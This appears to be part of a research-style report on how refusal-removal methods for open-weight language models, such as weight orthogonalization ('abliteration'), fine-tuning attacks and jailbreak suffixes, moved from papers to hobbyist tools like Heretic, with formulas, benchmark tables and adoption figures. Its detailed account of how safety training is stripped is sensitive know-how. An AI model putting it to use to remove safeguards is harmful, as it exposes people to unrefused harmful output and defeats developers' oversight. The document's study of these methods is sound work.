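# How alignment research techniques spread, get renamed, and lose their caveats online

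## Open-weight models, trained refusals and the places where methods circulate

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Researchers publish most of their methods in papers and on public forums, and people outside research have used several of them for their own purposes. The main example is weight orthogonalization, an edit to a language model's internal numbers that makes the model refuse far fewer requests. Researchers described it in 2024 while studying how refusal works inside a model. Hobbyists call it "abliteration" and use it to make what they call uncensored models, which are copies of public models altered to refuse less. 10a Labs' survey *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models on a single website by March 2026, made by abliteration and other means. As the method spread, people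 gave it new names and did not always repeat the limits that researchers had put on their results.

### Weights and refusals

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a short program that uses them to compute the next piece of a text. Training sets the weights. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a policy paper on open models, describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour, because they capture what the model has learned. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep their weights on their own servers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter them. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are well-known families of such models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that most developers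 who publish weights still withhold the training code and data. "Open-weight" is therefore a more exact term than "open-source".

After its first round of training, a model can continue text, but it may continue a harmful request as readily as a harmless one. Developers therefore train it further, using example answers that people write or people's rankings of the model's own answers. This shifts the weights towards the answers those people prefer, including refusals of requests the developer judges harmful. According to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, some harmful requests still get through, while users complain that models refuse innocuous ones.

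Refusal training leaves its result in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add filters around it, watch what users ask and close accounts. None of that comes with a downloaded file, and whoever holds the file can change any number in it. There are four main routes to fewer refusals:

- Further training, or fine-tuning, continues the training on new examples, such as ones in which the model complies.
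- Direct weight editing calculates a change to the weights without any training, as weight orthogonalization does when it removes the "refusal direction" from the model's internal signals.
- Model merging combines the weights of several models into one, so that a model which seldom refuses can pass that trait to the result.
- Prompting leaves the weights alone and looks for a wording, a jailbreak, that gets an answer in spite of the refusal training.

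Prompting works on closed models too, but the user has to repeat the prompt in each conversation. A change to the weights is permanent, and whoever makes it can share it as a file.

### The fine-tuning result of 2023

In October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues published clear evidence that refusal training is easy to undo, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They tested Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune by uploading examples to OpenAI.

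Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights, θ, and searches for a change, Δθ, that makes the supplied answers as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log p(answer | request; θ + Δθ) over the training examples. That sum has no term for preserving what the model learned earlier, so the model keeps its refusals only to the extent that training on the new examples happens not to change them.

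To measure the damage, the team wrote 330 harmful requests, thirty for each of eleven categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibited. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received a 5. In the version that the machine-learning conference ICLR published in 2024, Qi and colleagues gave these rates before and after training:

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
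|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples that teach obedience, with no harmful content (highest rate reached) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another ordinary instruction dataset | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Fine-tuning the closed model on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service. For Llama, the run with ten examples took five update steps. The last two rows matter as much as the first because they show that fine-tuning on everyday tasks, such as those in Alpaca and Dolly, can also weaken a model's refusals, even when the person doing it has a harmless purpose.

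As one remedy, the team mixed 100 examples of proper refusals into the 100 harmful ones. This cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. Only someone who controls the training can apply such a remedy. OpenAI could impose it on its customers, but Meta cannot impose it on a person who trains Llama at home. A 2024 Stanford HAI policy brief based on the paper concluded that once a company lets customers fine-tune a closed model, the model's risks move closer to those of an open one.

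Qi and colleagues stated the main limit of these numbers when they called their assessment of harm conceptual. GPT-4 judged whether an answer broke the usage policies, but judging whether it would help anyone do real damage takes experts in each field. The two models are also long out of date, though trained refusals are still easy to remove. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic tested the open-weight model GLM-5.3 with its safety restrictions removed, and the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests.

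Later arguments about publishing rely on this result. Qi and colleagues released their code, arguing that ordinary fine-tuning already weakened safety and that the code would not make the attack much more accessible. They gave their test requests only to researchers whose affiliation they had verified. Anyone who publishes a new way to remove refusals can argue similarly that if an easy method already exists, another makes little difference. The strength of that argument depends on whether the new method is easier for people who would never have used the old one.

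### Where researchers publish

LessWrong is a discussion site with a long-standing interest in the risks of AI. The Alignment Forum is a smaller, linked site for technical work on alignment, and its posts also appear on LessWrong. Members vote on posts and argue in the comments. Authors can post unpolished results within days of an experiment, and readers tend to think better of authors who say how sure they are and what they have not checked.

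arXiv is a free server for research papers. It moderates submissions but does not put them through peer review, and what it offers an author is speed, a public date and a document that others can cite. Conferences such as ICLR add the review. Their referees look for novelty and for careful comparison with earlier methods, and they commonly expect authors to discuss limitations. That gives researchers a selfish reason to write caveats down, since a referee who finds an unstated weakness can hold it against the paper.

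Review pays less attention to what happens to a method after publication. *You Had One Job* (2025), a paper on compressing models, includes a completed author checklist with a question about safeguards for "data or models that have a high risk for misuse". The answer given is that the question does not apply, because the work releases code for a method and no new high-risk model. That is reasonable for a compression method, but the question as worded would also exclude a method for removing refusals if no altered model were released with it.

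### Where hobbyists share

Hugging Face is the largest public site for sharing models. It held about 2.67 million of them in February 2026, when Wu, Yang and colleagues collected data for *Learning From the Best* (2026), and more than 3 million when NVIDIA agreed to buy the company that September. The site reports each model's downloads over the past 30 days and its total likes, and visitors can sort by either. Most models get little attention. After Wu and colleagues set aside recent and very small uploads, only 66,909 of the remaining 967,002 models had two or more likes.

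Among those 66,909, the most popular tenth had longer description pages than the bottom 80%, with more code examples and more links to GitHub and papers. This is a correlation, and well-known developers may write more. However, in an earlier experiment, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (*What's documented in AI?*, 2024) wrote detailed pages for 42 popular models that had little or no description, and weekly downloads rose moderately compared with a control group of 92.

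Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to break into systems or generate malicious code, but it does not clearly cover a model that merely refuses less. Stokel-Walker found that the company enforced the policy unevenly. In early October 2026, it took down one altered model marketed for cyberattacks, while others with similar descriptions stayed up.

On GitHub, a site that hosts code, users mark projects they like with stars and make their own copies, called forks, to modify. Studies reviewed by Wu and colleagues link stars to good documentation, steady maintenance and responsive owners, all of which favour code that a stranger can get running.

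Much of the talk happens on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum named in 2023 after Meta's first Llama model. It has since become a general meeting place for people who run models on their own machines. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of its posts, describes a mix of casual users, enthusiasts and industry practitioners, and places the forum in the top 1% of Reddit by size in April 2025. Readers vote posts up or down, and they share a practical interest in which models are good and what hardware they need.

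### Model cards

A model's description page on Hugging Face is called its model card. Researchers at Google proposed the format in the late 2010s, by analogy with nutrition labels. According to Hugging Face's guide, *Model Cards*, a card should describe the model, its intended uses and limitations, its training, its data and its test results. The card is therefore the natural place for a method's caveats once someone has used the method from a paper to make a model.

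Uploaders often leave out the section on risks and limitations, which is optional and which user studies by Hugging Face found the hardest to write. Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards from 2022 and found that 74.3% had a training section and 17.4% had a limitations section. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), an automated count over about 98,000 models, found technical limitations documented for 16.7% and safety risk assessments for 9.8%. The two counts used different methods, so they cannot establish a trend, but in both, only a minority stated limitations. Safety documentation appears to be even rarer for altered versions of other people's models. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) used a language model to judge the cards of 1,253 derivatives of one small Llama model and found that only 60 documented any safety-related aim or measure.

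Cards for popular models are somewhat better. Liang and colleagues found a limitations section in 39% of the hundred most-downloaded cards, and Chae and colleagues found safety-related fields in 75.2% of the top 500 in January 2026. But much of that text is general disclaimers that a model may produce harmful content, with no account of how anyone tested it. Within the top 500, downloads were unrelated to how much a card covered safety and governance. Hugging Face users seem to favor pages that help them run a model, with little sign that they also favor explanations of where it fails.

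An uploader who alters a model writes a new model card. If the uploader names the original in one of the card's fields, the site links to it, but the original card's warnings don't appear on the new card unless the uploader copies them. Similarly, if the card links to a research paper, the site adds a tag, but readers must open the paper to see any caveats the uploader hasn't copied.

### Quantization and the Ollama registry

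Most people who run models at home use quantized versions of the developer's files, which store each weight with fewer bits. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, small enough for an ordinary laptop. Quantization introduces rounding error, which grows as the number of bits falls. GGUF, a common file format for quantized models, typically holds weights at 2 to 8 bits.

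Ollama is a free program that runs such files and comes with a registry, an online library from which users can download a model with a single command. *OllamaDrama* (2026) explains that users can also upload models to a registry. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) describes the available models as quantized versions of the originals. Among the GitHub applications that 10a Labs found to use uncensored models, 43% mentioned Ollama in their documentation and 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face.

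Registry staff or volunteers usually do the conversion. Accounts that repackage other people's models in this way are called redistributors. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) found no record of a functional test in the registries she examined, so she tested 305 files from Ollama's official library on programming tasks. Seven files, all heavily compressed versions of small models, solved at most 6 of 164 tasks, although higher-precision versions of the same models worked. That failure rate of 2.3% is low, and Patodiya tested coding, not refusals. Still, a researcher's measurement applies to the weights the researcher tested, and the file on a user's laptop has usually been converted at least once since then.

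### From paper to laptop

Researchers and hobbyists use some of the same sites. Researchers put their code on GitHub, and hobbyists read the forums where researchers post. Labonne's *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* (June 2024), a community article on Hugging Face, cited a LessWrong post about refusal, presented the technique under its hobbyist name, and linked to code that readers could run in a browser. The article has 918 upvotes.

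Several things happened on that one page, and they are easier to judge separately. In reimplementation, someone outside the original team writes their own working code for the method. Packaging turns that code into a tool or finished model that people can use without understanding the method. Renaming replaces the researchers' term for a mechanism or finding with a label that describes a purpose. Caveats get lost when a new description leaves out the limits the researchers stated. Copying spreads the result to accounts and sites its maker does not control. The order varies, and some methods skip a step. For example, a jailbreak prompt hardly needs packaging because people can paste it as is.

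## The refusal direction: the finding and the limits its authors stated

In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported that one direction in a chat model's internal signals largely controls whether the model refuses a request. They posted the result on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum on 27 April 2024, and Labonne cited that post in June. The work came out of the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, in this case Neel Nanda and Wes Gurnee.

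The authors described the post as a preview of a longer paper. That paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), went online seven weeks later, on 17 June. Arditi and colleagues revised it in July and October, and it appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2024, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The post already included the method, the main tests and four stated limits. The paper added a comparison with other attacks, measurements of the method's effect on a model's other abilities, and further limits.

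The team had first tried to trace a "refusal circuit", the set of components inside a model that together produce a refusal. They found the rough outline of one but learned little from it. So they tried a simpler hypothesis, that many kinds of harmful requests switch on the same internal feature, and that this feature puts the model into a refusing mode. If so, erasing the feature should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and inserting it should make the model refuse harmless ones. The word "mediated" in both titles expresses this causal claim that the feature lies on the path from request to refusal.

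### Finding the direction

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, processes text in layers. For each word or piece of a word, it keeps a running list of numbers, usually several thousand, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. The list defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of numbers, and the list's component along it measures how strongly that pattern is present.

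Arditi and colleagues ran each model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, and recorded the residual stream near the end of each prompt, just before the model begins its answer. At each layer they then computed a difference of means:

r = (average over harmful instructions) − (average over harmless instructions)

Dividing r by its length gives r̂, which points the same way as r but has length 1. Suppose the residual stream had two numbers, with an average of (4, 5) for harmful instructions and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference r is (3, 4), its length is 5, and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8).

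Averaging cancels most of what varies between requests, such as the topic, and leaves whatever consistently separates the two sets. This gives a candidate direction for every layer. For the post, the team picked the candidate whose removal best suppressed refusals on a separate set of harmful instructions. For the paper, they also required that adding the direction cause refusals and that removing it barely change the model's behaviour on harmless requests.

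The evidence for the name "refusal direction" therefore comes from the effects of removing or adding the vector. The subtraction that produces the vector compares harmful requests with harmless ones, and when a model refuses nearly all harmful requests, this comparison can't distinguish harmfulness from refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), which adopts the method for the newer models Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, instead compares requests the models refused with requests they did not.

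### Removing the direction while the model runs

Let c be the output that some part of the model is about to add to the residual stream. To remove the refusal direction, the team subtracted the component of c that lies along r̂:

c′ = c − r̂(r̂ᵀc)

The term r̂ᵀc is a single number, the projection of c onto r̂. In the two-number example, an output of (5, 0) has a projection of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3. The part to subtract is therefore 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4), which leaves (3.2, −2.4). Nothing remains along r̂, because 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0.

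The second number in that example changed from 0 to −2.4. Removing a direction changes every entry in the list to which the direction contributes, rather than deleting a single entry. If the model also uses that direction for something unrelated to refusal, that information is removed too. Only tests on the whole model can show how much is lost.

The team removed the component along r̂ at every layer and every position in the text, but added the direction only at the layer it came from. Subtracting a fixed amount of r would also have weakened refusal, but it moves every request by the same distance, including harmless ones that had almost no component along r̂. Removing the component leaves those requests nearly unchanged, which helps explain how it can suppress refusals without disrupting ordinary answers.

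### Writing the removal into the weights

Removal at run time needs a program that intervenes in every step of the computation. Arditi and colleagues pointed out that a one-time change to the weights does the same job. The parts of a transformer that add to the residual stream produce their output by multiplying some input x by a matrix of weights W, so c = Wx. Putting this into the formula for removal gives

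c′ = Wx − r̂r̂ᵀWx = (W − r̂r̂ᵀW)x

Replacing W with W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW therefore produces the cleaned output directly. With r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), the edit multiplies W by a matrix with rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). A column (5, 0) of W becomes (3.2, −2.4), the same result as before. The authors named this weight orthogonalization because each column of the new matrix is orthogonal (at right angles) to r̂.

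An appendix to the paper proves that the two methods are equivalent for the whole model. The residual stream is the sum of everything the model has written to it, starting with the numbers that represent the input text. If the edit covers every matrix that writes to the stream, the stream starts out the same under both methods. The first layer then reads the same input and adds the same output, so the second layer does too, and so on through the last layer. The proof does not cover edits to only some of those matrices.

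Weight orthogonalization calculates its change from two averages, so unlike Qi and colleagues' fine-tuning, it needs no example answers. In the abstract of the conference version, Arditi and colleagues described the edit as "simpler and more efficient than fine-tuning". They also called it a rank-one edit, meaning that every column of the subtracted matrix r̂r̂ᵀW is a multiple of r̂. The edited model has the same size and format as the original, so the same programs can run both.

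### Testing the two predictions

The paper covers thirteen open-weight chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. For the first prediction, the team took 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set with ten categories such as fraud, malware and physical harm. Each model answered them with and without the direction removed, and the team scored every answer in two ways:

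- The refusal score was 1 if the answer contained a stock phrase of refusal, such as an apology or "As an AI assistant", and 0 otherwise.
- The safety score was 1 if Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, found no harmful content in the answer, and 0 otherwise.

The two scores partly cover each other's weaknesses. If the edit made a model produce gibberish, the refusal score alone would count that as a success because the model no longer refused, but Llama Guard would mark the gibberish as safe because it contains nothing harmful. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals across the thirteen models and made unsafe answers common, so the edit did more than remove apologies. Neither score measures whether an answer was accurate enough to help anyone cause harm, and neither did Qi and colleagues' GPT-4 grading.

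The second prediction, that adding the direction would make the models refuse harmless instructions, also held. Arditi and colleagues tested it on 128 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset for the post and 100 harmless instructions for the paper. When asked for five books about machine learning, Gemma 7B replied that providing such a list would be unethical. They called this half of the result unsurprising, since earlier work on activation steering had already increased refusals in a similar way.

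The two tests together make a stronger case than either does alone. Removing a direction might stop refusals only because it damages the model, and adding one might cause refusals only because it disrupts the model's processing. Those explanations have much more trouble accounting for the same vector working both ways, a result that held across five model families from different developers.

The post also included a plot in which harmful and harmless instructions separated along a single axis in the middle and later layers of Gemma 7B. The authors took this as strong evidence that the model represents refusal in one dimension. The plot is weaker evidence than the interventions because it shows only that the model distinguishes the two kinds of request, and that distinction might not affect whether it refuses.

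The team used the direction to study adversarial suffixes, strings of odd-looking text found by automated search that make a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. In a small Qwen model, one such suffix strongly reduced the signal along the refusal direction at the point where the answer begins. A random suffix of the same length had much less effect. The components that normally contribute most to the signal had shifted their attention from the harmful request to the suffix. The attack doesn't change the weights, but it appeared to work by suppressing the same signal that weight orthogonalization removes.

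### Comparison with other attacks

Arditi and colleagues compared the weight edit with existing jailbreaks on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a benchmark that uses a trained classifier to decide whether the model did what the request asked. HarmBench tests each model with its default system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's message. The team also tested their edited models without one. The table gives the share of requests on which each attack succeeded. GCG, in the last column, is an automated search that optimises a separate suffix for each request.

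| Model | Weight edit, default system prompt | Weight edit, no system prompt | GCG, default system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% | 34.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% | 83.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% | not reported |

On the Qwen models, a single edit did about as well as a search run separately for each request. On Llama 2, it did worse than GCG under the benchmark's rules, and on the 70B model it succeeded on fewer than 5% of requests. Most of the difference seems to come from the system prompts. Llama 2's default prompt is a long instruction to be safe and avoid harmful content, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. The most likely explanation is that the edit removes a model's own tendency to refuse but not its ability to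 follow an instruction to refuse.

The figures with a system prompt allow a fair comparison with GCG. The figures without one are a better guide for people who run a model at home, since they can leave the system prompt empty. Even without one, every model in the table failed to produce the harmful result for between a fifth and two fifths of the requests, so describing such a model as having "no refusals" would overstate these results.

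### What the edit did to other abilities

The post contained no tests of whether an edited model was still good at anything else. For the paper, the team ran several standard tests before and after the edit. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, and GSM8K of school mathematics problems. TruthfulQA asks questions that people often get wrong because of a myth or misconception. These are the scores for the largest model in each family:

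| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

The changes on MMLU and GSM8K are small and go in both directions, as expected from noise. On TruthfulQA, however, Arditi and colleagues found that the score fell in all thirteen models, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. The drops are modest, but a drop in every model is hard to attribute to chance.

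"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" notes that earlier researchers saw a similar drop in TruthfulQA scores after fine-tuning away a model's safety training. It suggests that the benchmark comes close to the subject matter of refusals, since its categories include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. The test scores alone cannot confirm this explanation, but if it is right, the direction also affects how a model handles dubious claims. An edited model might be slightly more willing to go along with a falsehood, which would matter even to someone who wanted it only for harmless questions.

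### The limits the authors stated

Both the post and the paper state limits near the end. Some appear in both, though the paper often puts them more strongly.

| Subject | Post (April 2024) | Paper (October 2024 revision) |
|---|---|---|
| What the direction represents | No claim; it may stand for "harm", "danger" or something no one can interpret | The same; "refusal direction" describes only what the vector does |
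| Other models | No certainty that the result will hold for future models, which may be larger or have different fine-tuning | The result may not extend to untested models, including larger and proprietary ones |
| How to extract the direction | The method is very simple, and a better one may give a cleaner direction | The method is probably not the best and relies on rules of thumb |
| How refusal works | Unclear how the model computes the direction from a request or turns it into a refusal | The account of adversarial suffixes is incomplete and rests on one model and one suffix |
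| Measuring side effects | No limit stated | Coherence is hard to measure, and every measure used has flaws |

The uncertainty about what the direction represents is the easiest limit to overlook, because the name "refusal direction" suggests that it represents refusal. If it represents harmfulness instead, removing it could weaken a model's ability to recognise harm, which would matter to anyone using the edited model to screen messages for threats. Later work has treated harmfulness and refusal as separable. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites an experiment that extracted a different direction for each.

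Arditi and colleagues described their paper's work on extracting the direction as an existence proof. They showed that each model has a direction whose removal suppresses refusal, and left the search for the best one to others. "A single direction" in the title therefore means that one direction is enough to produce the effect. The phrase is easily misread as a claim that a model has only one such direction. The experiments did not test that claim, and later studies dispute it, including *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026).

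The caveat about other models has become more important over time. All thirteen models date from 2023 or early 2024, and the authors said the finding might not hold for later ones, which could be larger or fine-tuned differently. Applying the edit to a newer model is therefore a new experiment, and its result can't be assumed from the 2024 scores.

The table omits the fall on TruthfulQA and the dependence on system prompts because Arditi and colleagues reported them as results, not as limits. They serve the same purpose as stated limits for someone deciding whether to use an edited model, and both appear only in the paper. A reader who learned the method from the post in May 2024 could have known about the first four subjects in the table, but had no figures for how much the edit might reduce the model's performance. Those figures were public from June onwards, but they were not in the abstract,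 where Arditi and colleagues wrote that the method "surgically disables refusal with minimal effect on other capabilities".

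## From forum post to one-command tool

On 27 April 2024, Arditi and colleagues published their forum post with a demo notebook, a page of code and explanation that Andy Arditi had written for Google Colab. Colab runs code on Google's computers and shows the results in a browser, so readers could repeat the main experiment without owning a powerful machine or writing the method from scratch. They still needed some understanding of what the code did. Other people later removed most of the remaining obstacles, and by November 2025 a user could alter a model from start to finish with a single command.

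### Working from the preview

Meta had released Llama 3 nine days before the post, and early hobbyist versions of the method used that model. One was hjhj3168's *Llama-3-8b-Orthogonalized-exl2*, an edited and quantized copy of the 8-billion-parameter version that people could use without the post or the notebook. It got 87 likes and 831 downloads in a month, on a site where most models get almost none.

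Another hobbyist, wassname, published a model and code for Llama 3. The script adapted the demo notebook to a simpler programming library and saved the edited model directly. It also calculated a separate direction for each layer, whereas Arditi and colleagues had removed one direction throughout the model. wassname guessed that Llama 3 needed this change because it was "smarter than Qwen and Gemma", but called this speculation.

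A user then reported that removing the directions while the model ran no longer stopped the refusals, but that the model with edited weights was more helpful. wassname replied that the run-time form was broken and that the edited weights mattered more. Arditi and colleagues later published a proof that the two forms of the method behave identically if both remove the same direction everywhere, so the script either contained a bug or had become a different method. In either case, the researchers' measurements did not automatically apply to its output.

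When someone asked for an edited version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, wassname declined, lacking the time and a large enough GPU, and predicted that others would do it. On 11 May, two weeks after the original post, someone described on LessWrong how they had applied the method to an agent built on Llama 3 70B. According to the page with the script, which also links to introductions to AI risk, wassname, like many others, worries that a superintelligent AI might kill everyone.

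On 7 May, the account FailSpy created the model card for *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated*, and a collection of similar models followed. FailSpy also wrote a library of ready-made functions, so users no longer had to write the code for the averaging and the weight edit themselves. Soon wassname was sending people with technical problems to FailSpy's code.

Labonne published the best-known explanation on 13 June. He simplified FailSpy's notebook, which FailSpy had adapted from the original authors' notebook, and introduced it with a short account of the residual stream and the refusal direction. Readers could follow the idea without reading the research, and Labonne pointed those less interested in the technical details to FailSpy's library.

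Arditi and colleagues' paper went online four days after the tutorial, so the early hobbyist models, the library and the tutorial all came from the preview, and Labonne cites only the post. For the preview, the researchers had chosen the direction whose removal best suppressed refusals, and for the paper they added the requirement that removing it barely change the model's behaviour on harmless requests. As a result, Labonne's procedure was closer to the preview's. It generated answers to four harmful requests with each of twenty candidate directions, discarded answers containing a stock refusal, and left a person to read the rest and choose, with no check on harmless requests in that step.

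Labonne then found that the edited model scored lower than the original on every benchmark in the comparison, whereas Arditi and colleagues saw almost no change on MMLU and GSM8K. The cruder selection may explain part of the difference. However, Labonne edited a merge of several models, a kind of model the researchers had not tested, so the two results are hard to compare directly.

### What Heretic automated

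By the end of 2025, hobbyists could choose among several tools. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) covers four open-source ones. A tool called llm-abliteration, originally written to remove censorship from Chinese models, processes a model in small pieces at reduced precision. It needs less than 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, while full-precision methods need 16 to 24. It finishes in about two minutes. Heretic takes about twenty times as long but became far more influential.

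The main contribution of *Heretic*, by the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann (p-e-w), was to automate the judgement that Labonne had left to a person. The program repeatedly edits a model and scores the result, and an optimiser uses the earlier scores to choose the next edit. Unlike the 2024 method, it varies how strongly it edits each layer and which direction it removes.

Heretic scores each attempt with two numbers. One is the number of refusals on a set of harmful prompts. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on harmless prompts, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability. If P is the original model's set of probabilities and Q is the edited model's, the divergence is

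D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens x. It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it becomes large when the edited model gives little probability to a token that the original favoured. By searching for edits that keep both numbers low, Heretic restores the check on harmless requests that the tutorial's selection step had left out.

Weidmann compared the result with two edits that people had made by hand to Google's Gemma 3 12B:

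| Version of Gemma 3 12B | Refusals on 100 harmful prompts | KL divergence on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97 | 0 |
| Labonne's edit | 3 | 1.04 |
| Edit by the account huihui-ai | 3 | 0.45 |
| Heretic's edit | 3 | 0.16 |

The comparison covers only one model and somewhat favours Heretic, which searched for low values of exactly these two numbers. Weidmann writes that such metrics "are no substitute for human evaluation", and supports the table with praise from users. Still, the table is reasonable evidence that an automatic search can match a skilled person at suppressing refusals while disturbing the model less.

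The search depends on a program that can recognise a refusal. Heretic looks for 33 stock words and phrases in the first 100 tokens of an answer. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) includes a check of this rule on stored answers from 42 edited models. The rule counted 32.0% of answers as refusals, within about half a percentage point of the figure from WildGuard, a trained classifier that had judged the complete answers. Searching the full text for the same phrases gave 39.9%, which was further from WildGuard's figure. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average, so the count may be less reliable for a single model. It seems to have been good enough for ranking trial edits against each other.

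Weidmann says "anyone who knows how to run a command-line program" can use Heretic. Altering Llama 3.1 8B takes about 45 minutes on an RTX 3090, a graphics card for gaming PCs. When the program finishes, the user can choose to save the model, chat with it or upload it to Hugging Face, so publishing it takes little extra effort. Weidmann told NPR that a very small set of companies decides what AI may say, which creates "a stifling intellectual climate", and that letting only the powerful have unrestricted models would "lock in power structures forever".

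Heretic made it possible to get decent results when removing refusals from an unfamiliar model, without knowing how to tell a good edit from a bad one. 10a Labs overstates the change when it writes that removing refusals took a working knowledge of transformer internals until Heretic appeared. FailSpy's library had been available since the spring of 2024, and other tools already chose a layer automatically, though by a rule of thumb and without testing the outcome.

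### Production before and after Heretic

Heretic's code was public for some weeks before many people noticed it, and its use evidently surged only once they did. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the GitHub repository to 21 September 2025 and recorded a single star for it nine days later. 10a Labs found no Heretic models on Hugging Face from October but 132 from November, which made up 55.5% of that month's original uncensored models. At some point the repository also reached first place in a daily ranking of GitHub projects.

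Across all methods, producers had published about 89 original models a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release. In the four and a half months after it, they published about 338 a month. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055. That second pair of figures is less dramatic than it looks, because a running total can only rise, so the rate at which new producers appeared is more informative. 10a Labs also reports that Heretic accounted for 54% of new originals in the first quarter of 2026. If its share was about the same throughout the later period, the figures work out as follows:

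| Monthly average | Before Heretic | After Heretic |
|---|---|---|
| All original uncensored models | 89 | 338 |
| Models made with Heretic | 0 | about 183 |
| Models made by other or unidentified methods | 89 | about 155 |
| New producers | about 29 | about 92 |

Heretic models make up nearly three quarters of the increase. Output from other or unidentified methods also grew, by about 66 models a month. Some of those may be unlabeled Heretic models, since 21% of all the originals carried no sign of how they were made. The rest are evidence that production would have risen somewhat even without Heretic.

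Several things besides Heretic could have pushed it up. Developers kept releasing new open-weight models for producers to alter. The account MuXodious, for example, used Heretic on 72 families of base models in 79 days. Demand was also growing. People had begun to build many more applications on uncensored models in mid-2025, months before Heretic took off. Some people who used Heretic would otherwise have made the same models with another program.

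The baseline of 89 is also a poor guide to what would have happened without Heretic. It is an average over 22 months, the first few of which came before Arditi and colleagues had published anything. If production was already well above 89 a month by the autumn of 2025, the jump was smaller than the difference between the two averages. 10a Labs sorted models by publication date but collected them in 2026, so its count excludes models deleted before then, and older models had had more time to be deleted. A language model did the sorting in one pass, and no human checked its accuracy.

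Even so, Heretic probably had more than a small effect. Its share went from nothing to more than half in a month, and new producers arrived about three times as fast as before. Its users were also more likely to continue. 10a Labs found that 48.7% stopped after one model, compared with 69–75% of people using fine-tuning methods. Heretic users averaged 4.6 models each, compared with 3.5 for people using TransformerLens, the research library behind Labonne's code, and 2.1 for those who fine-tuned on data without refusals.

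Heretic users had only a few months to publish a second model, so these figures may understate how many of them come back. But the tool probably attracted people who were already prolific, and accounts like MuXodious raise the average. Counting models each month per established producer, or per newly released base model, would separate the tool's effect from these other causes, which comparing two averages cannot do.

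### Why hobbyists preferred it to fine-tuning

Hobbyists could make a model refuse less without weight orthogonalization. In 2023, Eric Hartford published Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored, which he had fine-tuned on a dataset with the refusals removed, according to the LessWrong post *what does abliteration actually cost*. But orthogonalization became the more popular method. NPR reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, and that they outnumbered models whose makers had removed the safeguards in other ways.

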